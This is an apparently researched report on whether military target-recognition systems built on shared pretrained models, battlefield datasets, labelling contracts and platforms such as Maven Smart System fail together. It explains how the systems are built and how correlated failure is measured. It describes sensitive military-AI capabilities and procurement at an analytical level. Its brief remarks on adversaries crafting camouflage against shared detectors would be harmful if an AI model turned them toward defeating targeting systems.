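# Shared models, data and vendors in military perception, and whether targeting systems fail together

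## What military perception systems are and what monoculture means

Military perception systems are programs that turn the output of cameras, thermal imagers, radars and microphones into reports of what is present in an area, such as a tank at the edge of a wood or a drone approaching from the east. The part that finds and classifies military objects in the sensor data is called automatic target recognition (ATR). Armed forces had ATR long before the present wave of AI, but developers now build it with neural networks. A company or laboratory usually takes a model that somebody else has trained, often on civilian photographs, trains it further on images of military vehicles, and supplies the result, sometimes to several armed forces.

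Systems made in this way can share a source even when they look unrelated. Two armies may buy different drones from different firms and still depend on the same pretrained model, collection of battlefield images or supplier's updates. Their systems might then make the same errors at the same time, and neither army could count on the other to notice what it had missed.

### One image, from sensor to weapon

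Suppose a small drone with a daylight camera flies over farmland, and a T-72 tank stands under trees on the far side of a field. The camera records each frame as a grid of pixels, and the software shrinks it to the input size of its neural network. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by European research institutes and defence firms, used 640 by 640 pixels. At that size a distant tank covers very little of the picture. By the usual convention, an object is small if it fills less than 32 by 32 pixels. Fog, snow or darkness can hide much of the remaining detail.

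The frame then enters the backbone, the pretrained part of a vision system, which turns the image into features, long lists of numbers that later layers use. Some of these numbers are higher where the image has a hard edge or a certain texture, and others where it has something like a wheel or a turret. In YOLOv5, a popular detector, the neck, its middle part, combines features from coarse and fine scales so that one network can find both nearby and distant trucks. A detection head then places boxes on the image and gives each one a class and a confidence score, such as "tank, 0.41".

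The software shows the operator a box only if its score reaches a confidence threshold, which someone has to set. At a threshold of 0.5, the operator never sees the tank under the trees. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 brings up the tank, along with any bushes and sheds that scored above 0.3. Two forces could therefore run an identical network and get different results because they chose different thresholds.

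A perception system passes the detections it keeps to a person or a weapon. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, describes automatic target recognition (ATR) as detection, then classification, then tracking from frame to frame. With VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, the pilot confirms the target on a video feed and switches on the lock, and the drone then flies the last stretch by itself. ZIR, a kit about the size of a bar of soap, detects targets automatically and locks on from 1 km away. In the report, which covers the war to roughly the end of 2024, people still made the decision to attack.

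### How developers build such a system

Developers first train a network on a large, general dataset, a step called pretraining. A pretrained model that can serve as the starting point for many tasks is called a foundation model, a term that comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The pretraining data need not include anything military. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight detector families, seven of which were pretrained on MS COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday images with labels for cars and people as well as apples and suitcases.

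The next step is fine-tuning, which further trains the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, on data for a particular task. Developers can choose how much of the network to change. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a study from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compares the options on ten vehicle-recognition tasks using synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes. The study started with DINOv2, a public model pretrained on web images. Linear probing, which trains only a final linear classifier on top of the unchanged backbone, gave an average accuracy of 36.6%. Fine-tuning every weight gave 70.5%, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small number of trainable ones, gave 71.7%.

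Developers who build radar recognition on a photographic model therefore have a strong reason to change how the backbone behaves. If two militaries do this with different data, their models may differ more than their common origin suggests. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) points out that radar datasets as large as the photographic ones are much harder to obtain, which gives developers a reason to keep starting from the same photographic models.

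Perception systems are tested before fielding on images that were not used in training. A team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence keeps a separate validation set of tanks in varied colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath anti-drone nets. Liezenga and colleagues used 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway that had never been public, so no public model could have trained on them. They measured average precision, which rewards correct boxes and penalises false ones, and has a maximum of 100%. Without fine-tuning, the best detector scored 29.3%. On small objects seen from the air, no detector scored above 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Part of the shortfall is less alarming than it looks, because the correct box for a tank included the gun barrel and the detector's box sometimes did not.

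Fine-tuning on civilian drone footage raised the score of one version of the detector RT-DETR from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial views but lowered it from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground views. All these figures are averages for individual detectors, so they don't show whether different detectors missed the same vehicles, which a commander using two of them would want to know.

The finished model goes onto a chip in a drone, a turret or a sensor station, and from then on it needs updates because the enemy changes its paint, nets and decoys. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrained their models for this reason. One of its cases is Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles. When a new weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then upgrades the stations remotely. This is quick and cheap, but a faulty upgrade would presumably spread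 just as quickly.

The same method is used beyond purpose-built detectors. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) describe AI companies working with militaries to fine-tune commercial foundation models on military data, for uses including intelligence and targeting. They object that nobody can properly trace the data and human labour that went into such models. If they are right, a force may share a component with an ally or an enemy and have no record of it.

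### Misses, false alarms and misclassifications

A missed target is a real object that got no box, like the tank that scored 0.41. A false alarm is a box with no target in it, as when a thermal detector reports a warm rock as a vehicle. A misclassification is a real object given the wrong name, such as a civilian minivan labelled an armoured personnel carrier.

Misses and false alarms have standard rates. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) defines the false negative rate as missed targets divided by all targets present, and the false discovery rate as false detections divided by all detections. If 100 drones fly past and a detector finds 90 of them but also reports 30 things that are not drones, its false negative rate is 10% and its false discovery rate is 25% (30 out of 120). Moving the detection threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other. An operator can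 check a false alarm and reject it, but has no detection to check when the system misses a target.

Misclassification is often linked to a change of surroundings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Experiments on radar images suggest that this may happen because networks learn to associate vehicles with the ground they stand on. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), a network working from the background alone still named the right vehicle 74.9% of the time on MSTAR, a standard dataset with ten vehicle types, compared with 10% for guessing.

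Such a cue is useless once the vehicle moves. On a newer and harder benchmark with 40 types of vehicle, a model pretrained on radar images scored 16.8% when the test scenes differed from the training scenes, and 26.1% when its input was the vehicle alone. Pretraining on radar had made the model more dependent on background, though the comparison covers only one such model and one way of fine-tuning it. Accuracy also fell in Inkawhich's results on the same benchmark, where the fully fine-tuned DINOv2 got 99% of vehicles right under familiar conditions and 24.3% when the test scenes had more complex backgrounds than the training scenes. If two forces train their models on the same recordings, both models could well learn the same useless cue.

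### Monoculture, and the trouble with the crop analogy

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as the state "in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". In their hiring example, several firms buy one vendor's ranking of job applicants and receive identical lists. The military counterpart would be two armies that run the same detector with the same weights and threshold. Given the same frame, both would get the same bounding boxes, including any errors.

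Most real sharing is looser than that. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore widened the term to cover systems that share training data or a foundation model. They also proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems that share components will fail more often on the same individuals. Their tests, on civilian data, reliably supported the hypothesis for shared training data but gave mixed results for shared foundation models.

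The wider definition fits military software much better, but it includes almost everything. Sharing MS COCO would be enough to place seven of the eight detector families in the European benchmark in one monoculture. Calling two systems a monoculture in this sense tells us about their origins but not how often they fail together.

People often fill that gap with an analogy from farming. If every field grows the same variety of a crop, a pathogen that can kill one plant can kill them all, whereas some plants in a mixture of varieties would survive. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that computer security has long relied on this comparison. It explains the worry well but is flawed as evidence. Two detectors that were fine-tuned separately are not near copies of each other the way genetically uniform plants are. A pathogen also spreads from plant to plant, but one army's wrong label doesn't affect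 another army's software unless the two exchange reports. Uniformity also doesn't determine a farmer's total losses, since one hardy variety in every field may do better than a mixture of weak ones. And a drought kills plants of every variety, much as thick fog defeats detectors that share no components.

Raghavan has since made a similar point about the analogy. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a quick comparison with agriculture should convince nobody, and they judge monoculture to be less of a problem than its critics have supposed. Their cases are hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice, where nobody is shooting at the system, so the conclusion does not carry over to war automatically. The point about the analogy does. (The 2021 paper did not depend on it in any case, since its main result was that a shared algorithm can make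 decisions worse even when no shock occurs.)

### What it means to fail together

The question is how much more likely one force's system is to err on a scene when another force's system has erred on it. Suppose two systems each get 10 scenes in 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the second system will be wrong on about one of the ten scenes the first gets wrong. If it is wrong on six of them, it is six times as likely to err on those scenes as it would be if the errors were unrelated. Each system is 90% accurate in both cases, so their individual accuracy figures would not reveal the difference.

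Some failures would overlap even if systems shared no models, data or vendors, because some scenes are hard for every system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, so they may share vulnerabilities. A fair test of the effect of sharing would therefore compare systems that share a component with systems of similar quality that do not. No public study appears to have done this for fielded military systems, and the available evidence comes from civilian images, tabular records and language models.

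Joint failure, in the strict sense, means that all the systems err on the same input. In the simplest case, they make the same wrong classification, as when two armies' software labels a minivan an armoured vehicle without anyone having tried to cause the error. Two systems can also fail jointly in different ways, as when one misses the minivan and the other calls it a tank, and anyone measuring overlap has to decide whether to count such cases.

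A shared vulnerability to attack differs from a tendency to make the same mistakes on ordinary scenes, because an enemy is actively looking for it. The enemy wants a net, paint pattern or decoy that works against every system it may meet, and it can practise on a public backbone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists security vulnerabilities separately from other failure modes that systems built on similar models may share. The distinction is useful because two detectors might rarely err together on ordinary scenes and still both be fooled by one carefully made pattern. Testing them on ordinary scenes would not reveal this.

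Forces can also lose the same service at the same time, without any model misreading a scene. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the risk that a vendor's policies, update decisions or withdrawal of service will narrow what a military can do. Its background is a public dispute over military uses of the most advanced commercial models. Two forces using quite different models could lose both at once if the models ran on one company's servers. A model stored on a drone's own chip would keep working after the vendor withdrew, but it would get no more updates and would slowly become worse at detecting the enemy as camouflage changed.

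## Which platforms, datasets and models armed forces share

A detection usually passes through several suppliers' products before it reaches a commander. One organisation collects the training images, another labels the vehicles in them, and a third trains the detector. The detector runs on a chip from some supplier and sends its results to a command platform, the software officers use to view the battlefield and choose targets. Two forces can share one of these layers without sharing the others. Public information is most complete for the platforms, because governments announce the contracts, and least complete for the detectors, where misses and misclassifications arise.

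### Maven Smart System and its users

Palantir, an American data-integration company, makes Maven Smart System, which seems to have the widest reach of any command platform among NATO countries. The platform is one product of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI into military work and that includes automatic target recognition. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the platform draws on many data feeds, including Maven's target recognition, and shows them on a single map. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in drone or satellite video, a yellow box appears on the user's screen. The user can check the label, compare the available weapons and order a strike without changing programs. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, so an officer may see the output of several detectors alongside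 reports that involve no detector.

The Joint Staff, the combatant commands and offices across the Pentagon use the platform. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, but that estimate relies on Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that the platform would become a programme of record, which signals a long-term place in the budget.

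The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, is also a customer. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reports that the agency's director announced a $28 million award to give more of its analysts access to Maven. A larger Palantir contract, Glacier Bay, followed in September 2025. NGA's *Contract Announcements* list it at $646 million but do not describe what the money buys.

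NATO's military headquarters adopted Maven Smart System in 2025 and announced in June 2026 that it was ready for routine use across the alliance, according to a Reuters report of 16 November 2026 carried by CNA. Reuters also reports that the system is widely used in Ukraine. The headquarters' adoption does not mean that every member's army uses the software. A brigade might see NATO's map when it works under NATO command and use a different system at home.

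Poland has bought the Palantir platform for its own forces. Its defence ministry signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in UNN's *Poland has signed an agreement with Palantir on using AI for defense* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* that every military branch will receive the software. Jones (2026) gives its Polish name as Saturn in *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*.

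The Polish ministry says that only its armed forces will hold the encryption keys, servers and data, and that Palantir will have no remote access, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir*. If so, Palantir could not change the Polish and American versions at the same time. Poland would presumably choose when to install updates, so the two forces might run different releases for a while, but they would probably end up with much the same software.

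Britain's defence ministry signed a three-year agreement with Palantir in 2025. Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden also use Palantir products, but Fakti.bg notes that some of them do not have Maven. A count of Palantir's military customers would therefore overstate the number of forces that use Maven.

### The European search for alternatives

Several European governments want to rely less on American suppliers for critical military functions. They cite concerns about control, data and strategic dependence, and don't seem to be motivated by the risk of shared errors. Their choices could still lead armed forces to use a wider variety of platforms.

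France is developing a platform called Arcadia. Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the French procurement agency, told Reuters that Arcadia would include several suppliers, that the agency would award at least some contracts by the end of 2026, and that a version for use in the field should be ready by mid-2027. Even with several suppliers, every French unit could depend on a single firm's detector if, for example, one firm provides the map, another the planning tools and a third the computer vision.

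Germany wants to deploy a platform of its own from 2027 but has not yet chosen one. A single unnamed person told Reuters that the shortlist does not include Palantir. The same person said that the candidates would not match Palantir's capabilities but should achieve about 80% of what Germany needs within a year.

Helsing, a German defence company, unveiled a rival product called Clarity in November 2026. It says it could supply an initial version to the German army's brigade in Lithuania within months, but it has not yet sold one. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years. Poland is developing two systems, AIRON and NEFRYT, that could eventually replace the product it has just bought. The German armed forces and parts of NATO already use a European platform, SitaWare, from the Danish firm Systematic.

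Derk Boswijk, the Dutch arms procurement minister, told Reuters that European knowledge of military AI is "very fragmented, and that is the problem". Fragmentation probably is a problem for a buyer who wants a mature product soon, but it might also make joint failure less likely, because firms that work separately have more chances to make different choices.

Germany's army chief, Christian Freuding, made the usual argument for sharing, that armies fight in alliances and their systems have to work together. But systems can work together without a common detector, because two platforms could exchange an object's class, position and confidence score in an agreed format even if entirely different networks produced the data.

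### Who supplies the detectors inside Maven

Palantir is the main supplier of the platform, but the public evidence points mostly to other organisations as the makers of the models that find the tanks. CSIS reports that when the Pentagon divided responsibility for Maven in 2022, NGA took the geospatial work, including producing computer-vision models.

NGA in turn pays a contractor, ECS Federal, to deliver models under a contract called Canyonlands, according to the award notice in OrangeSlices AI's *NGA posts ECS Federal award details for $104M CANYONLANDS GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ECS supplies finished models, cloud environments where developers build and test them, and hardware for running them where network connections are poor. NGA awarded the contract without full competition on 19 September 2025, saying no other supplier could meet its needs. The contract was worth up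 to $104.3 million and had a twelve-month term, so another may since have replaced it.

ECS works as an integrator that finds other firms' products, connects them and drops them when they no longer suit. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors about this process between June 2023 and February 2024. ECS had brought in large companies such as AWS, IBM, Maxar, Microsoft and Raytheon, and smaller ones such as Black Cape, Clarifai and CrowdAI. At least 21 software and AI companies had helped develop the platform, and interviews suggested the number could be as high as 70.

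Some of these firms are better known for cloud computing or satellite imagery, so they may not all have supplied detectors. Clarifai and CrowdAI specialised in computer vision and are more likely to have done so, but Probasco does not say which firm supplied which model.

Her account of how vendors competed is more useful for judging whether systems fail together. The programme worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing and sometimes gave several computer-vision vendors the same task. Users could choose which algorithms to apply to their data. When soldiers noticed that one algorithm had got worse as the weather changed, they worked with its developers to improve it, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. Two units on the same platform could therefore have been using different detectors in the same month. But each round of competition may instead have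 ended with one winner that everybody then used.

That evidence is more than two years old. ECS's *The NGA Maven Program* (2026), a marketing sheet, still describes the company as Maven's prime integrator and mentions commercial and academic partners, but names none of them. No public list appears to identify the firms whose detectors run inside Maven today. It is also unclear from public sources which pretrained backbones those detectors started from, how many detectors cover the same task, and whether NATO, Ukraine or Poland receives NGA's models along with Palantir's software.

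NGA's models also have users outside Palantir's platform. The agency says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it feeds Maven's detections into multiple other platforms and shares models with partners for use in their own tools. It also plans to deliver models to the armed services for autonomous systems. Two American units using different software could therefore be reading the output of the same detector.

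The Pentagon may once have had few alternatives to Maven. In March 2023 an NGA official called it the "only performant" computer-vision programme in the Pentagon, according to *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023). The official was describing his own agency's programme, so the remark deserves some caution.

### Battlefield images and their labels

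Ukraine has begun to let allies use its collection of images from the current war. Its defence ministry runs Avengers AI Labs, a platform on which approved companies train and test models for drones and other autonomous systems. According to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026), the collection holds more than 5 million annotated frames. It also has sensor data on millions of detected objects, from tanks and infantry to Shahed attack drones. Most of this material comes from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system.

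According to the ministry, systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many detections were false alarms.

Ukraine signed an agreement to open the platform to Britain on 24 August 2026. A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. Pilot projects were already under way with Sintela, which makes fibre-optic sensors, and with the software firms Mind Foundry and Skyral. Officials called the arrangement the first of its kind, although Ukraine had announced in April that German partners would get data from DELTA to train their models. According to Livingstone, Ukraine had shared training data with allies before,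 but had never let a foreign country use the machine-learning infrastructure itself.

British companies cannot download the images. They have to work inside a secure perimeter, and Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. These rules keep the images under Ukrainian control, but they probably do less to limit the spread of models trained on them, because a company presumably wants to leave with a trained model that it can sell elsewhere. A British firm and a Ukrainian firm could then offer products that seem unrelated but were trained to recognise a T-72 from the same images.

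The overlap would depend on which parts of the collection each firm used. Some of the British work has little to do with spotting tanks. The first product, for example, should go to a defence site in Britain, to protect bases from protesters and people gathering intelligence.

Avengers is one of several such collections. Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom also gives developers access to wartime data, and European partners share a dataset called STORE. If Avengers and the Dataroom held some of the same recordings, an army that bought two detectors, one trained on each, would get less variety than it expected.

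In the United States, the clearest sharing is in labels, the boxes and names that annotators give to objects in training images and that detectors learn to reproduce. On 25 September 2025 NGA awarded its Sequoia labelling contract to a single company, Enabled Intelligence of Virginia. The contract is worth up to $708.3 million, though NGA may spend far less. It can run for up to seven years, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*, and NGA officials call it the US government's largest AI labelling project to date.

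The labels will support Maven in particular, along with other programmes in NGA, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Enabled Intelligence has partners on the contract, including BAE Systems and Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence), so more than one team may draw the boxes, though the partners presumably work to common instructions. NGA had also hired Scale AI in July 2024 to label Maven's data for a year, for $24 million, so some models now in use may have been trained on Scale AI's labels.

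For Luno A, which NGA (2024) announced as a $290 million award, the agency selected ten vendors to provide computer vision and analysis based on unclassified commercial data. Each vendor can use its own model, whereas Sequoia supplies labels that other people use to train models. In principle, NGA could compare ten independent analyses of the same harbour.

The ten are not fully separate. Every firm that NGA (2024) named for Luno A was also among the 13 vendors NGA chose in January 2025 for a companion award, Luno B, counting two Maxar subsidiaries as one company. Luno is also connected to Sequoia through Enabled Intelligence, which now labels images for Maven. Maxar brought in the company to help validate and verify its models for its first Luno A order. If Enabled Intelligence's annotators were wrong about what a certain vehicle looks like, they could introduce the error into Maven's models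 and miss it in Maxar's.

### Open detectors and recovered chips

Developers also share the public models they start from. The YOLO family of detectors is a likely example, because its pretrained versions are free to download and run quickly on a small computer. At least some drone makers short of time have probably started with one.

But a network's convenience does not show that a particular weapon uses it. Good evidence would be a statement from the developer or weights extracted from a captured drone. Published benchmarks are weaker evidence. The European institutes and firms that compared detector families on military vehicles were testing what would work, not reporting what armies had fielded.

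One pretrained model has documented use in Maven Smart System, but it is a language model. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude powered the platform's language functions, which help analysts question and summarise the data in ordinary words. The Pentagon has since told its vendors to remove Claude. Claude worked with detections that other models had already made, so we can learn almost nothing from its use about whether two forces' detectors would miss the same tank. It could still have affected what analysts concluded from those detections.

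Chips are easier to identify than software, because an engineer can open a crashed drone and read the markings. Investigators have found Nvidia Jetson modules in Russian drones. A Jetson is a small computer with a graphics processor, powerful enough to run a neural network on board without a radio link. Finding one suggests that the drone's makers wanted it to process images itself. The module does not identify which detection model the drone runs, since it can run a YOLO network, another public model or one that a Russian laboratory trained from scratch.

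A shared chip may still have some effect on errors. Limited memory and power lead developers to use small networks, and they often round the weights to fewer digits to make a network run faster. This rounding can change a borderline score. Two drones with the same module might therefore have similar weaknesses on distant objects, though this connection is much looser than having the same weights.

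The table lists the main suppliers and users in each layer.

| Layer | Supplier | Users | Date | What is publicly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command platform | Palantir (Maven Smart System) | Pentagon | Programme-of-record memo, March 2026 | Wide use; the current detector suppliers are unnamed (CSIS) |
| Command platform | Palantir (Maven Smart System) | NATO headquarters | Adopted 2025; ready for routine use June 2026 | Adoption by the headquarters, which does not cover every member's army (CNA) |
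| Command platform | Palantir (Maven Smart System) | Ukraine | In use by November 2026 | Wide use, according to Reuters (CNA) |
| Command platform | Palantir (Maven Smart System, as Saturn) | Poland | Signed 27 November 2026 | Price, length and Polish control of keys and servers (UNN) |
| Command platform | Several firms (Arcadia) | France | Planned for mid-2027 | The plan and timetable (CNA) |
| Command platform | Helsing (Clarity) | No confirmed buyer | Unveiled November 2026 | An offer to equip Germany's Lithuania brigade (CNA) |
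| Command platform | Undecided | Germany | Planned from 2027 | A shortlist without Palantir, from one unnamed source (CNA) |
| Detectors | ECS Federal and other firms, for NGA | US forces and partners | Contract of September 2025 | ECS delivers models; their original developers are unnamed (OrangeSlices AI) |
| Battlefield images | Ukraine's defence ministry (Avengers AI Labs) | Ukrainian and British firms | Opened to Britain August 2026 | Size of the collection and rules of access (Livingstone) |
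| Labels | Enabled Intelligence (Sequoia) | NGA, Pentagon, intelligence agencies | September 2025 | A single award with a ceiling of $708.3 million (NGA) |
| Computer-vision services | Ten vendors (Luno A) | NGA | September 2024 | Vendors' names and total value (NGA) |
| Open detectors | Public releases, such as YOLO | Any developer | Various | Free availability, which does not establish use in a given weapon |
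| Chips | Nvidia (Jetson) | Makers of some Russian drones | Various | The module, which does not identify the detector |

### Why a shared platform need not mean a shared detector

Suppose a Polish officer and an American officer are both using Maven Smart System to look at the same civilian minivan on a farm track. The Polish officer's detection comes from a drone with a detector trained by a Polish firm, and the American's comes from an NGA model working on a satellite image. Their screens look alike, but different models produced the two labels, so one could be right while the other is wrong. The platform allows for this. CSIS describes a March 2026 Palantir demonstration in which Maven Smart System took in detections from an outside company's AI.

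Now suppose that both officers receive NGA's detections, and that the NGA model has labelled the minivan an armoured personnel carrier. Both screens show the same wrong label. The American might take the Polish officer's agreement as confirmation, even though both labels came from one model. The platform contract would be identical in both cases.

A platform can also add its own errors. If it counts two reports of one vehicle as two vehicles, or hides every detection below a default score, all users with the same settings have the same problem, even if they use different detectors.

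Changing the platform, however, may leave the detectors closely related. Germany could choose a system without Palantir and run models on it trained on data from DELTA, while British firms trained theirs on frames from the same source. An investigator would need the name and version of each model, its starting weights and a list of its training data to establish how closely two forces' detectors are related, but contract notices contain almost none of this.

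## How to measure whether systems fail together

Suppose two forces run their detectors on the same 1,000 images, each of which shows one tank. Each detector misses 100 tanks, including 50 that the other also misses. The detectors find the same 850 tanks, and only one detector misses each of the remaining 100. Every measure of joint failure starts from a tally like this, so it needs both detectors' results for each image.

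The joint failure rate is the share of inputs on which all the systems err, which here is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. It measures how often a tank would get past both detectors, but not whether they miss the same tanks more often than they would by chance. If two detectors each missed half of all tanks and their errors were unrelated, a quarter of tanks would still get past both.

### H and κ

Bommasani and colleagues account for chance by dividing the joint failure rate by the rate expected if errors were unrelated, which is the product of the individual error rates. The result is the homogenization ratio, H. In the tank example, H is 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 5, so the two detectors miss the same tank five times as often as they would by chance. An H of 1 means the systems fail together as often as expected by chance, and an H of 0 means they never fail together. The same calculation works for three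 or more systems.

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), starts from agreement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from a statistic that social scientists use to compare human raters. Two systems agree on an input if both are right or both are wrong. The tank detectors agree on 850 + 50 images, or 90%. Unrelated detectors with the same accuracy would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). κ is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

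κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and a κ of 1 means that the systems are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. When both systems have the same error rate p, some algebra connects the three measures:

joint failure rate = p² + κp(1 − p)

H = 1 + κ(1 − p)/p

In the upper formula, p² is the probability that both systems would fail if their errors were independent, and κp(1 − p) is the excess over that probability. The table shows the effect of changing the error rate while κ stays constant.

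| Error rate of each system | κ | Joint failure if errors were unrelated | Actual joint failure | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 1% | about 5% | about 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.01% | about 0.45% | about 45 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The pair with an H of 45 lets through about one-eleventh as many tanks as the pair with an H of 5, so a higher H doesn't necessarily mean more joint misses. H can never exceed 1/p for two equally accurate systems, so it can rise much higher when errors are rare. A supplier could improve both detectors and see H go up. H should therefore always appear beside p. It's still useful for showing how much a planner would misjudge joint misses by multiplying the two error rates. With p at 1% and κ at 0.44, the planner would expect one joint miss in 10,000 tanks and get about 45.

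κ can mislead when the systems differ in accuracy. Suppose one detector misses 10% of tanks and the other misses 20%, including every tank that the better one misses. The weaker detector then never catches anything the better one overlooked, but κ is only about 0.62. A commander would learn more from a simpler figure, the share of one system's misses that the other also misses. That share is 100% for this pair and 50% for the pair with 1,000 images.

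### Hard scenes and the difficulty model

In the 1980s, software engineers studying N-version programming worked out how much hard inputs raise the chance that separately built systems fail together. In this method, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. The method relies on different teams making different mistakes. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

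Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who could all write the same program. For each input, they defined an "intensity", the proportion of those programmers whose version would fail on it. This is in effect the input's difficulty. If two programmers picked at random work without contact, the chance that both fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives

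joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The average difficulty is the average error rate, p, so multiplying error rates leaves out the variance in difficulty. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that each detector misses 2% of tanks in easy scenes, which make up 90% of the total, and 82% in hard scenes, such as those with a tank under a net in fog. Each detector then misses 10% of tanks overall (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82). Two detectors both miss 6.8% (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²), compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Three detectors all miss 5.5%, compared with 0.1%. Adding the third detector therefore cuts joint misses by less than a fifth, rather than the nine-tenths expected if errors were independent.

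Majority voting does even worse here. If three detectors each had a 10% miss rate and failed independently, a majority would miss 2.8% of tanks, but in this example it misses about 9.3%. Adding more detectors pushes the figure up towards 10%, because most of them miss the hard tanks and a larger vote is more likely to miss those tanks too. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar effect in one of their hypothetical cases, where seven versions worked better than any larger number. In another, the designer needed 17 versions to reach a target that five would have met if they failed independently.

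The two detectors in the easy-and-hard example have a κ of 0.64 without sharing a backbone, a dataset or a vendor, so a κ of 0.44 between two real detectors would not be evidence of a common origin. An investigator could sort the test scenes by range, weather and camouflage and measure κ again within each group. If the detectors still failed together much more often than by chance on equally hard scenes, a shared component would be a more likely explanation. Sorting can't capture everything that makes a scene hard, so it would also help to test unrelated detectors on the same images. This would take many pairs, because the model describes an average over possible developers and any two systems may happen to fail on quite different inputs.

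Differences in difficulty can also make joint failure less likely. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions built by deliberately different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that such versions can, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, if a daylight camera misses 2% of tanks by day and 18% at dusk, a thermal sensor has those rates reversed, and half the scenes are at dusk, then each misses 10% overall. Both miss the same tank only 0.36% of the time, so H is 0.36.

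### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of independence, which used 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes and determined whether to launch an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification and under instructions not to discuss the work.

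Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per case, and a discrepancy in any one of them counted as a failure.

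Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. The test statistic in the paper implies that programs failing independently would have failed together on about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

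Their tally of shared failures also shows that H and κ can describe the same pair of programs very differently. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed 936 times. Program 20 failed in all 323 cases where program 8 failed, so installing it as a backup for program 8 would have gained nothing in a million cases. H for this pair is about 1,070, while κ is about 0.51.

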